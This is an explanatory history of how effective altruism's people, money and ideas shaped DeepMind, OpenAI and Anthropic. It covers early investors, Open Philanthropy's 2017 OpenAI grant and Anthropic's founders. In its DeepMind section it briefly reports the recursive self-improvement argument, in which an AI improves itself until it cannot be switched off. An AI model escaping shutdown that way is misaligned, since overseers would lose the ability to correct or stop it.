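# Effective altruism's influence on the founding, staffing and strategy of AI labs

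## What effective altruism is and what counts as a tie to it

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and act on what they find. It grew out of a few charities and philosophers in Britain and the United States, took its name in 2011, and has since directed billions of dollars to its causes. Some of its members came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. People and money tied to the movement later helped start or shape three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

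Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it is now called Google DeepMind and makes the Gemini models. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit lab in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and a non-profit foundation now owns a large stake in the company. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive.

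People disagree about how much effective altruism (EA) influenced the founding, staffing and strategy of AI labs, and loose claims about who is "tied" to the movement make the dispute worse. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has argued that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The same report described Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Checking either statement requires a definition of what counts as a tie.

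### The ideas

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible. This rests on an empirical premise, given in the introductory essay *Effective altruism in depth*, that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If charities differed by only a few per cent, researching the differences would hardly be worth the effort.

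Impartiality is the moral half of effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a child in danger far away has the same claim on our help as a child drowning in front of us, and effective altruists mostly start from this argument. *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, grants that some special concern for particular people is reasonable and good. It pairs impartiality with prioritisation, the habit of asking how many people each option would help, because helping 100 people may feel no better than helping 10, even though the other 90 matter.

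Most attempts to do good may fail, so effective altruists compare them by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant is certain to save 10 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 5,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The second grant is better by this rule because it saves 50 lives in expectation (0.01 × 5,000).

Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), applies the idea with an explicit threshold. It measures benefits in units of the good that one dollar does for somebody who earns $50,000 a year. In July 2026 it lowered its threshold for health and poverty grants from about 2,000 units per dollar to about 1,000 (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At the new threshold, a health programme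 qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100, which means that the grantmakers value such a year at 100,000 units. They seldom attempt this kind of calculation for grants meant to make a catastrophe less likely, where Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful and relies on qualitative comparison and ranking. Its AI grants therefore depend more on judgement than its malaria grants do.

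Two further ideas matter for the AI companies. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Its most famous practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It extends impartiality to people who do not exist yet. Because there could be very many of them, longtermists give special weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The best-known books on longtermism are *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers.

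An effective altruist need not be a longtermist or think about AI at all. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* explains that its staff promote principles over conclusions because they are more confident in the principles than in most projects that people in the movement pursue. One of these ideas, cause prioritisation, means comparing whole problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability before choosing one to work on. It can lead one careful person to bed nets and another to machine learning.

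### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, before the movement had its name, to find the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply. Its grants still go to global health and poverty. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

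Meanwhile, two small groups had formed around MacAskill and Ord in Oxford. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. In late 2011 the groups decided to share a legal parent organisation, which their members voted to call the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The movement then became known as effective altruism, after the charity. CEA now runs the EA Global conferences and the movement's online forum and supports local groups, but it has no authority over people who call themselves effective altruists. *Building sustainable momentum*, published by CEA, reports that the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years.

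Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2025) still listed CEA as one of the foundation's own projects in the year to June 2025, while the trustees were moving projects into separate entities. "Effective Ventures" on a CV can therefore refer to quite different jobs.

Most of the money has come through another channel. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and partnered with GiveWell. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna, who had often been advised to follow her passions, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by the Chronicle of Philanthropy that if all major donors did so, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities to help.

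On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It had already helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and said the change was meant to help more donors do the same. It therefore turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join. Outside donors had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion for 2025.

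### Five kinds of tie

A person or company can be tied to effective altruism (EA) by self-description, a job at an EA organisation, money, shared ideas or personal relationships. Commentators often infer one of these ties from another, and any such inference can be wrong.

The first possible tie is self-description, but calling oneself an effective altruist doesn't indicate a view on AI. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises an EA Survey answered by roughly 1,850 people. AI risk and global health were the top priorities, with animal welfare now in the same tier. A self-described effective altruist at an AI company may have joined the movement out of concern about malaria or the welfare of chickens.

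People who work at an EA organisation also do not necessarily agree with what it funds. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and American policy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls that he at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

Funders can give money to people who share none of their commitments. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $150 million to other grantmakers, including the Gates Foundation, to spend in areas where they had more expertise, but this did not make the Gates Foundation an EA organisation.

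People can hold effective altruism's ideas after dropping the label, or without ever adopting it. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, names Dario Amodei among those who took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge as students. The pledge is good evidence of what he believed about charity at the time, but it doesn't show whether he accepts the label now, and according to AFP he does not want it.

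Personal relations are the weakest of the five kinds of tie and perhaps the most quoted. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now also works at Anthropic. The marriage makes it very likely that she knows effective altruism's ideas well, but it would take separate evidence to show whether she holds them or runs a company by them.

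People are EA-affiliated if they have described themselves as effective altruists or held a post at an EA organisation, as Karnofsky has. They are EA-linked if their known tie is weaker, through money, shared ideas or personal relations. Judged only by her marriage, Daniela Amodei is EA-linked. The date of a tie also matters, since a pledge made at university and a salary received today are different facts about a person.

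### Older groups and a wider field

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and it soon shifted its focus to making superhuman machines safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risk. LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better, followed in 2009 and became the centre of what its members call the rationalist community. These circles and the charity evaluators began to mix towards the end of the 2000s. If a company founder learned to fear AI from the Singularity Institute in 2008, for example, crediting effective altruism would be an anachronism.

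Rationalism and effective altruism have since mixed so much that few people could draw a clean line between them today. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for advising donors on AI safety grants, has Yudkowsky among its evaluators and Moskovitz among its first funders, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The two traditions still have different founders and somewhat different temperaments, and they began with different questions: how to think, for rationalists, and whom to help, for effective altruists.

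AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, is also distinct from effective altruism. An engineer can test whether a model will help somebody break into a hospital network without holding any view about impartial charity, and many safety researchers are not effective altruists. Some of the funding also comes from outside the movement. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database, partly built on estimates, that tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety money from over 700 funders since 2003, eight years before the phrase "effective altruism" took on its present meaning. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic among the backers. Manifund expects the foundation that holds the stake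 in OpenAI to give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder on the list, far behind Coefficient Giving at $1 billion.

### Does global health get more money than AI?

Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, objects to equating EA with AI safety. He told AFP in November 2026 that AI now gets more emphasis than any other cause, but that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI".

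Moore's figures, which Giving What We Can compiled from a survey of more than 70 organisations, are the best check on this. They cover money the organisations moved in 2025 to charities that an evaluator had recommended or funded. Moore used Claude to help split the money by cause, and the split is rough.

| Source of the money, 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
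|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations counted | ~$2bn | ~50% | ~30% | ~10% |
| Coefficient Giving | ~$1bn | ~35% | ~50% | ~10% |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient's money | ~$490m | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | ~$490m | ~40% | ~20% | ~10% |

In dollars, that is about $1 billion for global health and $600 million for catastrophic risks. The second figure includes pandemics and other dangers as well as AI, so Robinson is right about 2025. The gap was wider in 2024, when catastrophic risks received about 20% of roughly $1.2 billion.

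But the average does not describe Coefficient Giving, the funder that matters most to the AI field. There the order is reversed, and catastrophic risks already received half of the money in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

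Health giving has jumped as well. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, in what it called a one-off surge, and GiveWell expected its own total for the year to approach or pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) promises growth across the rest of that portfolio but gives no total. Still, one funder's AI commitments for 2026 are about as large as everything GiveWell expects to grant. Other donors with roots in or near the movement are also funding AI work. Manifund's estimates for the year include $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. Global health may well still receive more than AI in 2026, but "much more" seems to describe earlier years.

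All of these figures are imprecise, and they mostly understate AI funding. Moore had no 2025 figures from several funders, including Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest AI grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Totals differ even for the same funder and year. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 AI giving at $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient reports $351 million for a narrower set of programmes.

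A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a forum post that tried to chart the trend, raised the deeper difficulty that being an "EA funder" is a matter of degree. Plenty of foundations paid for evidence-based health programmes before the movement existed and still do. If they count as EA funders, global health easily receives the most funding, but the same broad definition would also have to include governments and companies that pay for AI safety.

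### What influence means

A tie shows that influence was possible. Influence itself is a counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act in question. If Y is the outcome of interest, such as the date on which a company opened or the size of its safety team, then

effect = Y (with the act) − Y (without the act).

What happened with effective altruism's involvement can be observed, but what would have happened without it has to be argued for. The usual mistake is to assume that nobody else would have provided the money or taken the job.

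Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning, a cause far from AI, can be judged against an unusually good baseline. Before 2024, philanthropists spent about $10–15 million a year on the problem worldwide. The organisation then gathered twelve partners who together committed over $125 million. Its effect was probably large, but some of the money would have arrived anyway, because one of the donors had independently decided to work on lead and had suggested the joint fund.

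Coefficient Giving's claim to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015 onwards is harder to assess. Berger adds that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when the funding began. That is relevant evidence, since a small grant can change a lot where there is no other donor. But the Singularity Institute had already been at work for fifteen years by then. It is defensible to say that the money made the field grow sooner and larger than it otherwise would have, though nobody knows how much sooner.

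For the AI companies, the useful evidence depends on the kind of tie. For an investment, it matters whether other investors were ready to put in the same sum on similar terms. For an employee, it matters who else would have taken the job and what that person would have done differently. Votes and minutes can show whether a director was decisive. The influence of ideas is the hardest to trace. Documents from before a decision help, as does knowing whether a company with few EA ties did the same thing at about the same time. But that comparison can mislead because the companies hire from and copy one another, so a practice that effective altruists began at one company may appear a year later at a rival that has none.

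Testimony also needs some discounting, because grantmakers have reason to exaggerate what their money did, and executives who want to shed an unpopular label have reason to play down the movement's influence. An admission against the speaker's own interest is more credible than either kind of claim.

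## Early money for DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders raised their first money in 2010, about a year before effective altruism had a name. People sometimes list DeepMind as a company started by effective altruists because some of the people who helped its founders later joined the movement or became close to it. Testing that claim requires looking at what each investor wanted and why.

### DeepMind's first investors

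In 2010 few people would pay for attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three DeepMind founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Demis Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute started in 2006. Shane Legg read Yudkowsky's arguments and discussed them on LessWrong.

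Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he himself had once been the second-best player in the world under 14. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million) and became the first major investor. Hassabis already had Thiel in mind as an investor and might have found another way to reach him, but a similar investor would have been harder to find.

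About two years later, Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and the two had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. On this account, he learned to worry about AI from someone who was building it, and no EA organisation played any part.

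The third investor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he doubted that AI was dangerous until he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He also read Yudkowsky online. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a talk at an EA conference, he said the argument that persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement. A system that is good at improving AI could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and soon become impossible to switch off.

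Tallinn was a smaller investor in DeepMind than his reputation suggests. By his own account, he missed the first round, invested in the second and third through his investment fund, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was also a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*.

He told Semafor that he took such stakes to "displace money that doesn't care." On the podcast Manifold, he said he also wanted a voice in the companies, and that he stayed a small investor to avoid accelerating them.

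A worried investor's money can displace an indifferent investor's only if a company has more willing investors than it needs. If money is short, the worried investor's money adds to what the company can spend on building AI. DeepMind may have been closer to the second situation. It became uncomfortably short of funds before the sale, and by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

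A 1% stake also has the drawback of displacing little of other investors' money and carrying few votes, so any influence Tallinn had at DeepMind must have come mainly from his directorship and his standing with the founders.

By 2018 he was telling effective altruists that he supported almost only non-profits, because an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other. He invested in an AI company again when Anthropic started. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", complaining that companies were concerned in private but reluctant to act on it in public. His judgement deserves some weight because an investor gains nothing by admitting this, though it covers all his AI investments rather than DeepMind in particular.

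### The terms of Google's purchase

By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept these conditions, so they sold DeepMind to Google for $650 million.

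The terms were probably not the only reason Hassabis chose Google. According to the *Book review*, he rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but lost out to Google.

I̶t is the founders who deserve the credit for the conditions, and they could insist on them because two very rich companies were bidding.

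Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest for the oversight board. Neither Metz and colleagues nor the review credits an investor with either condition. Musk's stake may instead have helped to interest Google in the company, because he boasted about the stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive.

The oversight board, which was meant to keep AGI in careful hands, first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. By the end of the year, both were backing OpenAI, a direct rival to DeepMind in developing AGI. According to the passage of Mallaby's book quoted in the *Book review*, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis.

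The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*, another review of Mallaby's book, counts every governance experiment in the book as a failure. The military condition has also held up poorly. Google pledged company-wide in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Google had bought out the early investors, so they could do nothing about any of this as shareholders.

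### An older circle or effective altruism?

Metz and colleagues describe Yudkowsky as a leader of a community whose members called themselves rationalists "or, in later years, effective altruists". If both names refer to one community, EA helped to start DeepMind, although Tallinn's airport conversation and Thiel's investment both came before the movement had its name.

A reasonable reply is that effective altruists count GiveWell among their achievements, although it also predates the movement's name. If so, they can't disown Yudkowsky's institute merely because it is older than the name.

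The reply refutes the argument based only on dates, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's funders were acting on EA ideas. GiveWell was already comparing charities by how much good they did per dollar, as effective altruists do. But Yudkowsky's circle was arguing about superintelligence, and a person could accept all of its arguments without caring about impartial giving. Thiel and Musk invested for reasons that had little to do with charity.

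Hassabis's connection to effective altruism is looser still. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its assumption that a "singleton", meaning a single project ahead of all others, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it.

If effective altruism influenced DeepMind, it was most likely through Tallinn. His hosts at the 2018 conference introduced him as a longtime effective altruist, and he invested in the later rounds, when the movement was taking shape. But his worry about AI came from Yudkowsky in 2009, and Tallinn held about 1% of the company. It seems fair to credit the older circle with an important introduction and some of the founders' ideas about risk, but effective altruism with very little.

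### How OpenAI began

By 2015 the effective altruism movement existed, and the older circle's ideas had spread well beyond that circle, in large part through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue badly specified goals, and that its makers might not get a second chance to correct them. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. In a February 2015 blog post on the dangers of machine intelligence, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. At the end of a follow-up post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Altman was therefore discussing AI risk with at least one leading effective altruist months before OpenAI was founded.

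The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and people who feared the technology, and led to an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The conference helped make the subject respectable. In 2018, Tallinn thought the most important change of the previous eight years was that people could talk about AI safety in public without being ostracised.

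Musk would quite possibly have helped to start OpenAI without Bostrom's book and the conference. His worry about AI went back to his lunch with Hassabis, about two years before the book came out, and he was angry at having lost DeepMind. At his birthday party in July 2015 he argued late into the night with Page, who looked forward to humans merging with machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. OpenAI grew out of a dinner Musk had a few weeks later with Altman and several researchers.

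The ideas probably mattered more for Altman and for recruitment. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, offered ten leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes this partly to OpenAI's non-profit status and notes that many leading researchers feared existential risks from AI.

Musk, Altman, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and other backers from the technology industry pledged $1 billion to launch OpenAI in December 2015. EA organisations did not supply this money. Open Philanthropy did not initially agree with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought that this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for instance if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI later published material closer to that view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy saw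 no clear disagreement left.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a much bigger proposal. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director.

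Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

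Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to labs that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art, and were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution). It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also reasoned that safety researchers would need such labs to work in if academic research fell behind, and that a lab that took the risks seriously would make the subject more legitimate.

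Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would be useful in many possible futures to a research programme designed for one.

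The forecast about OpenAI has held up well, since ChatGPT came out less than six years later, but that doesn't show whether the partnership was worth the money. Open Philanthropy's first question for its follow-up was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders have seen little of the answer, partly because board discussions are confidential.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and counted the existing informal relationships in the grant's favour, because they would help the two organisations communicate.

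Open Philanthropy's disclosures do not remove the risk of bias. It based its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, and two of its advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They may have had little influence on the decision, since Open Philanthropy didn't name the advisers it had relied on and also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. Its judgement about OpenAI's importance was also correct. Its claim that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy is harder to check, and friendship could more easily have biased it.

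According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organization generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that were already under public discussion or that readers needed in order to understand a grant.

### How large was $30 million?

The grant looks larger when compared with the donations OpenAI actually received than with the amount pledged. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts donations in the first four years at about $137 million, roughly a third of it from Musk. The total was less than a seventh of the amount pledged.

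| Compared with | Amount | Size of the $30 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges to OpenAI, December 2015 | $1bn | 3% |
| Donations OpenAI received in its first four years | ~$137m | ~22% |
| Musk's share of those donations | ~$45m | about two thirds |
| Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant to Yudkowsky's institute | $3.75m | eight times as large |

The 22% figure assumes that the four-year total includes the whole grant, as the payment schedule suggests. By March 2017, fifteen months after the launch, donors had probably given much less than $137 million, so the promise of $10 million a year may have mattered more then than the percentage implies.

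The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman criticised the grant early on, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was still too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, namely endorsement as a safety project. He thought the two organisations were validating each other, partly through the grant.

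The argument is persuasive if OpenAI really had $1 billion behind it, since a lab with that much hardly needs another 3%. It is weaker if one counts only the money OpenAI received, because few organisations would treat a fifth of their donations as a formality. OpenAI may have wanted both the money and the endorsement. The endorsement would have been valuable because Open Philanthropy also funded groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2017), Yudkowsky's institute, whose researchers took the dangers of AI as their starting point.

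OpenAI was already running when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million. Without the grant, OpenAI could have asked its first backers for more of what they had pledged, or turned to outside investors before 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Whether the grant sped up AI depends on how easily OpenAI could have done either, and people still disagree about that.

### Buying research and buying a seat

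OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Such a grant pays for particular work, and the funder can read the results and stop paying if they are poor. But the funder has no say over what else the lab builds or when it releases a model.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support, which the lab could spend on anything. In exchange, Open Philanthropy got a vote on the board that controlled the lab, regular access to the staff and a share in overseeing safety work. It did not announce any minimum that OpenAI had to spend on safety, and it noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art.

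A director also holds a board seat personally. He owes a duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to the donor who helped put him there, and the other directors can outvote him. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year, and the board removed Altman in 2023.

DeepMind's leaders listened to Tallinn because he was a shareholder and director, until Google bought the company. The founders then secured promises from Google but could no longer enforce them as shareholders. Open Philanthropy owned no part of OpenAI and had no claim on its profits. For its $30 million, it got a board seat, like the one Tallinn had held at DeepMind, and through that seat a stated role in overseeing safety and governance.

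## How Anthropic was founded and who paid for it

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for a board seat and a close relationship with its researchers. Less than four years later, several of those researchers left to start a rival, Anthropic. Of the three labs, Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism (EA). Two of its founders have long been involved in the movement, and most of the money it raised before 2023 came from people in or close to the movement.

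### The founders before 2021

Anthropic counts seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Some lists add Ben Mann, who left OpenAI with them. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, but they made that promise long after the founding, so it is weak evidence of what they believed in 2021.

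Dario Amodei has by far the longest record. He was a physics student at Princeton when he found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He had several long conversations with its staff before his *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* appeared on GiveWell's blog in June 2010. He had given $10,000 through GiveWell and narrowed the choice of recipient to VillageReach, which improved the delivery of childhood vaccines, and Stop TB, which gave governments money to treat tuberculosis.

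GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB averted a death, usually an adult's, for $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, so by his values Stop TB was two to three times more cost-effective. He still chose VillageReach, because he could follow most of the steps by which its vaccines reached children, whereas Stop TB gave drugs to governments and he couldn't see what happened next. He also thought of a donation as a vote on what philanthropy should look like, and wanted to reward a small charity for careful execution.

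The journalist Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this sort of arithmetic "unbecoming" and, citing a New York Times investigation of 5 November 2026, writes that Amodei first leaned towards the tuberculosis group and later changed his mind. The post itself shows no later change of mind. Amodei weighed the deaths and picked the vaccines in the same piece, because cost-effectiveness was only one of his three criteria. (Toby Ord turned up in the comments to dispute the weighting, on the grounds that a child has all of an adult's remaining years ahead and some more besides.)

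By 2010, Amodei shared the ideas and donated accordingly. The post does not mention AI. He had been giving to health charities in poor countries since 2006, before GiveWell existed, so GiveWell seems to have refined a habit he already had.

Amodei's next tie to effective altruism was an advisory role at GiveWell. GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012) lists him, by then at Stanford's medical school, among a group of young scientists who met Holden Karnofsky to discuss how science works and how to improve it. Paul Christiano, later his colleague at OpenAI, was also there. GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts on January 29, 2014* (2014) gives Amodei's title as "Scientific Advisor, GiveWell". Because GiveWell is an EA organisation, he was EA-affiliated by January 2014. By March 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with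 Karnofsky.

It is less clear whether Amodei called himself an effective altruist in those years. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) counted him among "members of the effective altruism community" when it wrote about an October 2013 meeting on its strategy, but those were the institute's words. According to the transcript MIRI published, Karnofsky had asked for the meeting because he kept having conversations with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, in which they couldn't believe what the institute was doing.

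Amodei opposed Yudkowsky in every recorded disagreement he took part in. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that optimises for smiling faces instead of happiness and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, and Amodei and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. Amodei was therefore already arguing about AI risk with people in and around the movement seven years before Anthropic was founded, and he was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

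Daniela Amodei's connection to effective altruism goes beyond her marriage to Karnofsky. The couple's 2017 wedding website, which Shultz quotes, says they were "both excited about effective altruism". This is good evidence that she shared the movement's ideas at the time, but she didn't call herself an effective altruist there, so she is best described as EA-linked. Both Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes. Karnofsky joined Anthropic only in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so his job there has no bearing on the founding.

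There is much less evidence about the other co-founders. Shultz, again citing the Times, writes that other future co-founders were keen on the movement while they shared a house in San Francisco, but gives no names. Kaplan, Olah, Brown, Clark and McCandlish seem to have left nothing from before 2021 comparable to the blog post or the wedding website. Housemates' memories of an interest in the movement are evidence of shared ideas at most.

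The founders' own account of how they met has little to do with any movement. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, Kaplan jokes that he had worked on physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario Amodei kept showing him results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that the models were very general. Olah met both men when he was 19 and later had the desk next to Amodei's at Google. Clark was a journalist who had charted the progress of image recognition in 2014 and failed to interest editors in it. He asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter at double his salary, knowing it would refuse, and resigned the next day.

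One Anthropic founder's story does have a link to the older circle around Yudkowsky. In 2016 this founder asked several advisers how to help with AI safety. Some said it required being extremely good at decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose and a favourite subject at MIRI. Others doubted that powerful AI was coming at all. OpenAI's staff said that an engineer could help, and their answer persuaded the founder.

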